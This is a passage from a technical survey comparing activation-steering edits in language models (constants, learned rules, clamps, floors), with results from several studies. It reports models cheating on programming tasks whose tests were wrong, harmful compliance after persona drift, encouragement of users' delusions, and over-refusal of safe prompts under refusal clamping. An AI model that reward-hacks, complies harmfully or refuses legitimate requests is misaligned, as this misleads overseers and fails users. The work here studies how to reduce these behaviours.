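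Hsu and colleagues tested the method on eleven tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and a grandiloquent writing style. The prompts did not mention the desired behaviour. For each task, the learned rule and the constant used the same directions, acted on every token, and were tuned on ten example prompts with completions. The table gives the average accuracy on 50 test prompts per task.

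| Edit | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Learned rule | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Constant, random direction | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Learned rule, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

The learned rule did better in all four models, but its advantage depended strongly on the task. Averaged over the models, it gained 34 points on step-by-step arithmetic and 22 on translation. For positive sentiment it gained only 1.5 points, and for grandiloquent style it lost almost 5. A constant push seems to be enough when nearly every word should change in the same way, but translation and reasoning need different changes at different points in the answer.

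This comparison controls for the direction but not for the number of trained parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned rule has about 131,000 trained parameters, while the constant is a single number shared by all layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the learned rule with a random direction scored 72.4, higher than the constant with a good direction. A random direction has no connection to the task, so the weights $c$ must account for much of that score. The rule is equivalent to training a small additional component in every layer, so its success is poor evidence that scaling the existing projection would beat adding a constant.

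A simpler rule keeps the constant and learns only when to apply it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier for each layer to distinguish text with an unwanted property, such as toxicity, from neutral text. On every token, the classifier outputs a probability $h(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the edit multiplies the push by it. Applied to additive steering, this gives

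$$x' = x + h(x)\,a\,d$$

Like scaling an SAE feature, this rule uses one vector to detect a signal and another to steer, but unlike scaling, it never adds more than $a$, however strong the detection. It can also work when the added direction is absent from the activation, because the classifier detects a different signal. If the classifier learns nothing and always outputs 0.5, the rule simply adds $a/2$ every time.

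Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the methods under the same limits on side effects. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by at most 3 percent. The table gives the percentage of toxic completions for a difference-in-means vector.

| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
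|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Constant times probability | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Matching edits this way is better than giving them the same nominal strength, and it measures what a user would care about. The gated edit does better because both limits concern text that is mostly not toxic. The classifier weakens the push on such text, so the gated edit can use a larger constant before it reaches the limits. A second demonstration steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with the constant edit started writing about computer code. With the gated edit at twice the nominal strength, it continued the story.

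Hsu and colleagues also tested this gated rule and found little benefit. It scored 49.0, 67.7, 75.4 and 76.6 in the four models, from smallest to largest, close to the constant's scores. They suggest that the rule does poorly because it shares one overall strength across all layers, and because its classifier learns when to steer but not how strongly. The two studies' results also differ because every prompt in Hsu and colleagues' test called for steering, so an edit gained nothing by leaving unrelated text alone.

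## Studies that clamp a feature to a fixed value

A study that only clamps features can show that clamping changes a model's behaviour, which target value works best and what harm the change does, but not that adding to the features would have done worse.

Clamping and adding are the same edit on tokens where the feature is inactive, and nearly the same when the target value is high. Several of the best-known clamping experiments used inactive features and high targets, so their results probably apply to adding as well. They don't apply to scaling, because scaling has no effect on an inactive feature.

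### Landmarks, code and flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet to check that the features influence the output as their labels suggest. The table lists some of their examples, with each clamped value given as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | Target | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Inner conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word, after being asked to |
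| Errors in code | 3 | Produced an error message for correct code |
| Addition in code | 5 | Gave 3 instead of 2 as the result of multiplying 1 by 2 |
| Flattery | 5 | Praised a user for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist statements and condemning itself for them |

Clamping can change more than the topic of an answer. Clamping the addition feature changed the result of a calculation, and clamping the inner conflict feature made the model more honest about its abilities. But Templeton and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often clamping a feature has the expected effect.

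Templeton and colleagues found the inner conflict feature because it was already active just before the model's answer, so scaling could also have raised it to the target of twice its maximum. If its value was half the maximum, for example, a factor of 4 would have reached that target.

In 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude with a strengthened Golden Gate Bridge feature online for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. These answers follow the instruction and include the concept, both of which raise an answer's score on AXBENCH. The announcement doesn't give the feature's strength or any measurement of quality, so the demo can't be compared with AXBENCH's low average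 for clamping.

Templeton and colleagues also compared clamped features with added vectors in seven cases where clamping had worked. For each case, they built a difference-in-means vector from a few examples and added it at a range of strengths. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This doesn't show that clamping is better than adding, because the two methods also used different directions. The choice of cases also favoured the features, since clamping them had already worked in all seven.

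### Why the targets are so high

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature well above its maximum to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because they raised only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features are active together.

Their data illustrate the idea. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features respond to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of bridges, and the names of landmarks. Suppose each has a value of 10. If their directions are at right angles, their sum has length $10\sqrt{5}$, or about 22. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, the length is about 39. A single feature would need 2 to 4 times its normal value to match these lengths. Even five identical directions would give a factor of only 5, so a target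 of 10 times the maximum would need more related features or another explanation.

If this guess is right, raising several related features together should work at lower strengths, or work better. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering two or eight features at once scored only marginally better overall than steering one. This is only weak evidence against the guess. All eight features were specifically about the tower, so they may have duplicated one another, and the experiment left out features for Paris or for towers in general. Noisy scores also make it hard to find the best combination of eight strengths.

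*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also raised several features together, clamping each feature in a group associated with hazards to one or two times its average value on true positives (hazardous cases that were correctly identified). The paper concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

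The targets may have been too low. Twice a feature's average can be below its maximum, whereas Templeton and colleagues usually needed values above the maximum. Clamping a feature to its average also lowers it wherever it was above average, which weakens the signal in the clearest cases. Using the average as a minimum instead would have avoided this. Modest clamping of these features was therefore not enough, but a higher target or a different edit might have worked.

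### Social and political attitudes

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They chose the features based on the texts that activate them rather than their effects, and varied the steering factor from −20 to 20.

It is unclear whether the study clamped the feature or added to it. The paper describes its method as adding a constant in the direction of the feature and calls it additive steering, but for the details it refers to the paper by Templeton and colleagues, who clamped. If the factor is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, as it is in their paper, the two edits differ little at a factor of 5, but at a factor of 1 they could differ a lot on text where the feature is already active.

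Durmus and colleagues measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge. Accuracy stayed fairly steady for factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. To their surprise, the range was about the same for all 29 features. This supports using a feature's maximum as the unit of strength, at least for features from the same SAE. The range also suggests that clamping reduced the model's general ability in the Golden Gate Bridge example, because the target of 10 is twice the upper limit.

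In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the completions used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, the model used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, the steering was too strong for the model to follow the instruction. Its answer was still about gender and work, but it talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

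Within the usable range, features often had the expected effect on political questions. Raising the factor for an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Steering with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47 points.

Other effects were harder to predict. The same change in factor for the gender bias awareness feature increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent, although a user might have expected it to reduce the score, and increased the age bias score by 13 percent. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. A feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, and texts on the same topic can take opposite sides.

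Prompts can cause similar side effects. Durmus and colleagues also prompted the model to hold various views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers was 16.3 percent with a prompt generally supporting abortion rights and 51.5 percent with one generally opposing abortion. This 35-point gap is larger than the effect of the anti-abortion feature. The model seems to have learned that certain political views go together, so a more precise edit might not remove the side effect.

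The most useful feature for reducing bias was one for presenting multiple perspectives. At a factor of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A neutrality feature also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

Durmus and colleagues suggest that their method may produce internal states that are extreme for the model, and that scaling already active features might give better control. They list scaling among the methods they did not try, so their results can't show whether it does better.

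### Refusal

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse dangerous requests more often. They gave the model one such request, which it refused, and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidate features to 12 and checked which one most consistently increased refusals on a sample of 250 questions.

They tested clamping the chosen feature to 10 and to 12, in the SAE's raw units. For comparison, they also tried a system prompt (an instruction given before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates in the table come from WildGuard, a set of prompts that includes adversarial ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

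| Measure | No steering | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

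Clamping the feature to 10 made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but did not make it better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without steering and 50 points with the feature clamped to 10. At 12, the gap shrank to 28 points because the model also refused most safe prompts.

This result can be expected from a clamp, which gives the refusal feature the same value on every prompt and so removes any information the feature carried about whether a request is harmful. Adding a constant to the feature would have kept the differences in its value between prompts. It is uncertain whether this would have kept more of the gap in refusal between harmful and safe prompts, because adding a constant also raises refusal on safe prompts, and the model has other features that can represent harm.

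The range of usable clamp values was narrow in O'Brien and colleagues' study. The model's answers mostly began to change above a target of 10. Raising the target from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 points, but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34.

The losses on these tests are surprising because the questions are harmless and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it developed a strong preference for answer C. The SAE's imperfections can't explain the losses, since the edit kept the reconstruction error.

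Clamping a feature unrelated to refusal can also lower accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which made the model discuss philosophy in answers to unrelated questions. In some cases, benchmark accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A large change to the activation at every token may be harmful whatever the feature represents, partly because normalization then shrinks the rest of the activation. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation.

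A refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave a better trade-off on WildGuard. Clamping it to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and refusals of safe prompts from 3.1 to 11.9 percent, so the gap between them grew from 57 to 68 points. But accuracy on MMLU fell by 9 points, and clamping a refusal feature had substantial side effects in both models.

For a user who only wants more refusals of dangerous requests, the system prompt was the better choice against multi-turn attacks, because it reduced successful attacks slightly more than clamping to 12 did and left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged. On single prompts, the model refused many more unsafe requests with the feature clamped to 10 than with the system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious, which would leave ordinary questions unaffected.

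### Images

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can be steered in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used CLIP to compare each image with 5,000 words, which gave a probability for each word. They then clamped one feature on all parts of the image and recorded how the probabilities changed.

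Their steerability score sums the squared changes over the words. If a clamped feature moves all the probability onto $n$ words in equal shares, and those words had almost none before, the score is about

$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

A feature that concentrates the probability on a single word scores close to 1, and one that spreads it over ten words scores about 0.1. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1.

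One study clamped features to 150 because higher values caused no further change. It found that 1,322 (11 percent) of the 12,000 features sampled from layer 11 were steerable. About 100 of these moved all the probability onto one concept. Clamping a dragon feature, for example, made the model choose "dragon" for any image. Clamping a feature labelled "apache" spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

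This is one of the few estimates of how often clamping works on features that nobody picked for their effects. It may be too low, because a feature can represent something that none of the 5,000 words describes well. It may also be too high, because the score measures only how concentrated the effect is. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, even though the words are unrelated.

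The target of 150 also makes the test a poor guide to moderate steering. When the model labels every image "dragon", its output no longer depends on the image. A language model steered this hard would ignore its instructions. Adding 150 to the feature instead of clamping it to 150 would probably have had almost the same effect, since values above 150 changed nothing.

Scaling might be able to change more features in CLIP than in a language model. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on a typical part of an image, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for GPT-2. But most of the 49,152 features are inactive, so scaling could not have produced a dragon in an arbitrary image.

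### Speech and the problem of accumulating pushes

The clearest theoretical case for clamping comes from speech. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) describes how to make a speech model talk faster or slower by clamping the projection on a dense direction to a fixed value. The model generates sound piece by piece and continues in the voice it has produced so far. If steering makes one piece faster, the next piece starts out faster too, and an additive edit then speeds it up further.

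A simple model shows how this could accumulate. Suppose that each piece inherits 80 percent of the previous piece's projection and that the edit adds 5 every time. The projection is 5 on the first piece, 9 on the second and 12.2 on the third, and it approaches

$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.8} = 25$$

Clamping a speech-speed feature at 5 sets its value to 5 on every token. If the feature is at 0 on the first token and already at 4 on each later one, the clamp adds 5 to the first and only 1 to each of the others. If the speech becomes too fast and the feature rises above 5, the clamp lowers it back to 5, which slows the speech down.

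In this example, adding 1 each time would also bring the projection to 5 eventually, but the speech would speed up gradually instead of having the right speed from the start. The user would also need to know how much carries over from one piece to the next. Clamping avoids both problems, so it is a natural choice for a property that should stay constant, such as speaking rate.

The argument is weaker for a topic in written text. One mention of the Eiffel Tower makes another more likely, but the value of the Eiffel Tower feature rises and falls from word to word. Users usually want the text to mention the tower occasionally, rather than have it equally present in every word.

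### Comparing objects, attitudes and refusal

The clamping studies differ too much to show which kind of concept is easiest to steer. The table includes the social bias study, although that study may have added to the feature instead of clamping it.

| Feature | Model and layer | Strength | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 10 times the maximum | Selected examples |
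| Eiffel Tower | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 15 | 8.5, or 1.8 times the maximum | Ratings by a language model |
| Social and political views | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | Up to 5 times the maximum without major damage | Multiple-choice tests |
| Refusal | Phi-3 Mini, 6 | 10 to 12 in raw units | Refusal rates and benchmarks |
| Sample of 12,000 features | CLIP, 11 | 150 in raw units | Probabilities of 5,000 words |

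The raw strengths can't be ranked because activations have different lengths in different models and layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their length grows roughly in proportion to depth, so a target of 8.5 is a much larger intervention at layer 5 than at layer 25. Strengths given as multiples of a feature's maximum activation are easier to compare, but those used for the two landmark features still differ by a factor of more than five.

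How features are chosen also affects the results. The landmark features had clear labels, O'Brien and colleagues picked the refusal feature because it increased refusals, and the social features were chosen without testing their effects. These differences may partly explain why the results for landmarks and refusal were more predictable.

Success also means something different for each kind of concept. A landmark demonstration succeeds if the model brings up the landmark whatever the prompt, so the edit can act the same way everywhere. An edit to a social attitude should change one set of opinions and leave others alone. Refusal is more demanding because the model should refuse some requests and answer others. A clamp that acts on every prompt therefore suits the landmark much better than it suits refusal, even if the features are equally easy to steer.

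A fair ranking would need to take features of all three kinds from the same SAE and clamp each one as strongly as possible without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than, say, 2 points. Repeating the test with adding instead of clamping, under the same limit, would also show whether the better method depends on the concept.

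## Raising a direction only when it falls below a floor

Clamping a refusal feature to one value made Phi-3 Mini refuse many safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. A floor is more selective because it raises a token's projection onto the direction only when that projection falls below a threshold. This suits a property that a model normally has but sometimes loses.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) is the fullest study of this edit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured how far a chat model has moved from its usual persona, the helpful Assistant, and used a floor to keep the model in that persona.

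### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wrote a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the fully role-playing responses. They also recorded 1,200 responses from the model acting as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages, computed separately at each layer:

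$$\text{axis} = (\text{average as the Assistant}) - (\text{average over all roles})$$

A high projection on the axis means the model is acting as its usual self, and a low one means it has moved towards some other character. In conversations with simulated users, the projection stayed high when the topic was coding or writing, but fell when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

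Low projections also correlated with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first response was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. High values therefore do not need correcting, which is a good reason to use a floor instead of a clamp.

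The correlation is only moderate because many characters other than the Assistant are harmless. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, so a floor on this axis raises the activation along it for both, even though the demon gives harmful answers more often.

### How the floor works

For a direction $d$ of length 1, a projection $p$ and a threshold $t$, the update rule is

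$$x' = x - \min(p - t,\ 0)\,d$$

This is the floor clamping formula from earlier, written differently. Lu and colleagues call the method activation capping, which is confusing because the rule sets a minimum. Replacing "min" with "max" would set a maximum instead.

Suppose the floor is 10 and three tokens have projections of 4, 9 and 15. The table compares the floor with a clamp and with adding 6 to every token, which is just enough to bring the lowest one up to 10.

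| Edit | Starting at 4 | Starting at 9 | Starting at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 10 | 10 (+6) | 10 (+1) | 15 (0) |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 (+6) | 10 (+1) | 10 (−5) |
| Add 6 | 10 (+6) | 15 (+6) | 21 (+6) |

The constant adds 6 to the second token's projection, which is only 1 below the floor, and 6 to the third's, which is not below it at all. The excess is greater in ordinary text, where low values are rare. If 90 tokens out of 100 have a projection of 15, nine have 9 and one has 4, a floor of 10 adds 15 units in total and the constant adds 600.

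In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) also argue that if every edit has a small chance of causing an unwanted side effect, editing fewer tokens makes a side effect less likely over a long answer.

These advantages depend on the direction being dense, because applying a floor to an inactive SAE feature is the same as adding a constant. A floor leaves activations on ordinary text unchanged only if the property is normally present.

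### Calibrating the threshold and the layers

To choose a floor, Lu and colleagues looked at the projections of 912,000 recorded responses, some from the model as the Assistant and some from the model in other personas. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections. They also varied which layers they edited, in blocks of 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring layers in Qwen3-32B and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama 3.3 70B.

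Setting the floor at the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability. The best layers to edit were 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Lu and colleagues had to edit several layers at once to get a useful effect, possibly because after a single edit, later layers write the drift back into the residual stream.

A floor is easier to apply at several layers than a constant addition. Adding 6 at each of eight layers adds 48 units in total. With a floor, most of the correction happens at the first layer, and later layers add more only if the projection has fallen below their own thresholds.

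The paper doesn't make clear which end of the distribution its percentiles are counted from. Lu and colleagues report that the 25th percentile is close to the projection of the average Assistant response. If they counted from the low end, about three quarters of the recorded responses would project higher than the average Assistant response, although most came from prompts that gave the model another persona. They also describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, but counted from the low end it would be a looser floor. Both remarks make sense if they counted from the Assistant end, which would put the 25th-percentile floor above about three quarters of the responses. Anyone who uses "the 25th percentile" in their own code should check which end it is counted from.

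On either reading, the floor is near the Assistant's average, so roughly half of ordinary answers should fall a little below it and get a small push.

### Fewer harmful responses, with abilities preserved

Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful request. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Over the same settings, they found no overall loss on four benchmarks:

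| Benchmark | Ability | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some settings even improved a few of the scores slightly.

Without any edit, the models in the study gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of such prompts, so a 60 percent reduction from those rates still leaves 26 to 35 percent.

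The result may also be somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests, so new prompts might show a smaller reduction. They compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. None of the benchmarks measures fiction or role-play. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that lowered the projection most, so the floor might make a model worse at writing a convincing villain.

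They also replayed several long conversations in which the unedited model had come to encourage a user's delusions or isolation. Given the same user messages, the model with the floor remained supportive but gave more measured answers and suggested contact with other people. These cases were selected, and people or other models played the users, so the cases illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

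### Comparing the floor with a constant

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues added the axis at one middle layer on every token. This also reduced harmful responses significantly, mostly by making the model redirect the request instead of refusing it. But they didn't compare this method directly with the floor or run the four benchmarks on the model while using it, so the study doesn't show whether the floor does less damage for the same gain in safety.

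A later study of the same axis suggests that adding a constant can reduce harm about as much as a floor does. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) added a constant along the axis in Qwen3-32B while the model answered harmful requests in nine languages. At the largest strength they report, the rate of clearly harmful assistance fell from 51.1 to 22.9 percent, a reduction of 55 percent. Lu and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, so the similarity to their 60 percent may be a coincidence. It is still unknown how much a constant of that size impairs performance on ordinary tasks.

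Meek and colleagues compared floors with constants along one direction. They wanted to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. They gave the model a list of principles against cheating and recorded its reasoning. To get the direction, they took the average activation where the reasoning cited the principles and subtracted the average over the rest of the reasoning. They then removed the list from the prompt and edited the activations at layer 35 on every reasoning token.

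| Edit | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Floor at 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Floor at 10 | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Add 16 | 3% | 83% | 68% |

Each percentage comes from 60 attempts, so the difference between 10 and 3 percent is only four attempts. The difference in honest submissions is more convincing, with 35 for the highest floor and 48 for the smaller constant. The last column, which uses the same tasks with correct tests, weakly suggests that floors preserve ability better, but differences of a few attempts could easily be due to chance.

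The constant probably did better here because the property was missing to begin with. Meek and colleagues used floors on this direction because the model doesn't otherwise think about the principles, so a floor has no good behaviour to preserve and raises the reasoning only to a preset level. A higher floor might have matched the constant. In a second test, on 309 questions outside programming, they set the floor at 40. Cheating fell from 42 percent to 30 percent with the floor, and to 27 and 29 percent with constants of 24 and 32. The confidence intervals of all three edits overlap.

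The Assistant persona is normally present, so a floor can restore it when it weakens. But adding a constant works at least as well as a floor for introducing references to a list of principles, which are normally absent.

### Floors inside and above the normal range

How a floor behaves depends on where it lies relative to the values that occur naturally. Suppose that the projections follow a bell curve. If the floor is $z$ standard deviations above the average, the share of tokens it lifts is $\Phi(z)$, the proportion of a standard bell curve below $z$. The average lift over all tokens, in standard deviations, is

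$$\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$.

| Position of the floor | Tokens lifted | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1 below | 16% | 0.08 |
| At the average | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 above | 84% | 1.08 |
| 2 above | 98% | 2.01 |

A floor two standard deviations below the average changes almost nothing on ordinary text. A floor at the average, roughly where Lu and colleagues put theirs, raises the value along the direction for half the tokens, though most only slightly. A floor two standard deviations above the average gives nearly every token the same value, as a clamp would, and so erases nearly all the natural variation along the direction, which later layers may be using.

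Raising the floor even further makes its effect resemble adding a constant, as with a very high clamp. For the three tokens with projections of 4, 9 and 15, a floor of 100 adds 96, 91 and 85 units. Most of the floors in AXBENCH were above the normal range, so that experiment gives little information about floors within that range.

A low floor does nothing until the property has almost disappeared. Useful floors lie between the values seen in good and bad behaviour, and the width of that range depends on how well the direction separates the two. Lu and colleagues tried the same method with the main direction along which the role vectors vary. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 in the middle layers, but floors on it reduced harmful responses less than floors on the Assistant Axis did.

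### Thresholds set in English

A floor can also be above the normal range because the range has moved. Yoo and colleagues re-extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They then measured where the model's ordinary, unprompted persona lies in each language relative to the English floor, averaged over layers 46 to 53.

Only English had an average above the floor. A floor meant to leave normal behaviour alone would therefore change it in all 30 other languages. Languages with less text on the web generally fell further below the floor. A language's position on the English axis had a correlation of 0.831 with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of websites.

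The direction also differed between languages. The cosine between a language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Measurement noise explains little of this difference, since two separate extractions of the same axis had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

| Languages | Average cosine with the English axis |
|---|---|
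| 11 with the most web text | 0.846 |
| 10 in the middle | 0.777 |
| 9 with the least web text | 0.577 |

For safety, the threshold may be a bigger problem than the direction. When Yoo and colleagues added a strong push towards the Assistant, the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as each language's own axis did. With a weaker push, each language's own axis did better by 1.8 percentage points. Adding a constant gives the same push wherever the model starts, so it needs no calibrated threshold and can work with a slightly wrong direction, whereas a floor needs an accurate direction and a calibrated threshold.

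Yoo and colleagues did not run the model with a floor, so its effect in other languages is unknown. A floor could even improve safety, because it would push hardest in languages where models tend to be less safe. But it would also apply those pushes to harmless questions, and the benchmarks that showed no loss of ability do not cover this case.

The obvious remedy would be to calibrate a floor for each language, but some languages leave less room for one. Yoo and colleagues measured the distance along the English axis between the model's ordinary persona and its most harmful responses. At layer 32, this distance averaged 12.7 units in two languages with a lot of web text and 7.6 units in three languages with little. A floor between ordinary and harmful behaviour would have to be placed more precisely in those three languages.

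Thresholds may also need adjusting between tasks. Meek and colleagues found that projections were distributed differently on tasks other than programming, and set aside 91 questions to choose new thresholds.

### Floors on the cosine

Putting the floor on the cosine instead of the projection makes the threshold less dependent on the scale of activations. The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, so a projection of 10 gives a cosine of 0.2 in an activation of length 50 but 0.05 in one of length 200. Since later layers normalize the activation before they use it, the cosine is closer to what they receive.

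For an edit, a cosine floor of $c$ amounts to a projection floor that changes from token to token. If $q$ is the length of the part of the activation at right angles to $d$, the required projection is

$$t = \frac{c\,q}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the floor is about 5 for the shorter activation and 20 for the longer one. The shorter activation already has a projection of 10, so it needs no edit, while the longer one needs 10 more units to reach its floor.

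Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use a cosine floor in training. They want a model to be able to describe, when asked, a hidden behaviour it learned from fine-tuning. In their main test case, the model answers in French whenever a prompt contains a certain marker. They train a small set of extra weights to push the activations towards the behaviour's direction. If the push is too strong, the model starts answering in French instead of reporting that it does so.

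To prevent this, they compute a second direction, $s$, from 168 pairs of responses. One response in each pair describes a style or language in plain English, and the other performs it. The floor is a penalty during training,

$$\max(0,\ \tau - \cos(x, s))$$

averaged over layers, where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the layer's average. The penalty is zero above the threshold $\tau$, so training is free to change the activation there. Kutsyk and Zieliński set $\tau$ for each layer from 18 responses that described the behaviour in English and 97 that were in French. It lies halfway between the 1st percentile of the first group and the 99th percentile of the second. The two groups did not overlap at any layer.

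With a moderate push, the floor raised the share of correct reports in English from 5.2 to 16.6 percent. With a strong push, it raised the share from 1.4 to 30.6 percent and reduced the number of answers in French from 12 to 1 out of 500. The moderate push produced no French answers without the floor and seven with it, so the improvement there didn't come from preventing French.

The height of the floor mattered a lot. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried two rules that set $\tau$ from the response pairs alone, without French examples. One gave 29.6 percent correct reports, and the other gave 4.2 percent, slightly fewer than with no floor. Part of this variation is probably chance, since small changes in the strength of the push also moved the result between 1.8 and 35.2 percent.

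They then tried a floor as an ordinary edit, without the trained weights. They added the behaviour's direction to the activations and put a floor on the projection along $s$. The table gives results for 500 answers to questions about the model's own behaviour.

| Edit | Correct reports in English | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Strong constant | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Strong constant with a floor | 0.4% | 1.8% |
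| Gentle constant | 3.6% | 0.0% |

With the floor, the model almost never answered in French, but it produced hardly any correct reports. Adding a smaller constant without a floor also avoided the French answers and did better on reports, so steering less strongly worked better than correcting the side effects of steering too strongly.

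## Reducing a feature: setting it to zero, below zero, or only when it fires

Scaling can't strengthen a feature that is inactive on a token. But when the goal is to reduce a concept, an inactive feature usually needs no edit, because the SAE detects nothing to remove on that token.

The table shows six edits applied to two tokens, one where the feature is inactive and one where its value is 6. The amount each edit adds is in brackets.

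| Edit | Starting at 0 | Starting at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale by 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (−6) |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (−6) |
| Subtract 6 | −6 (−6) | 0 (−6) |
| Scale by −2 | 0 (0) | −12 (−18) |
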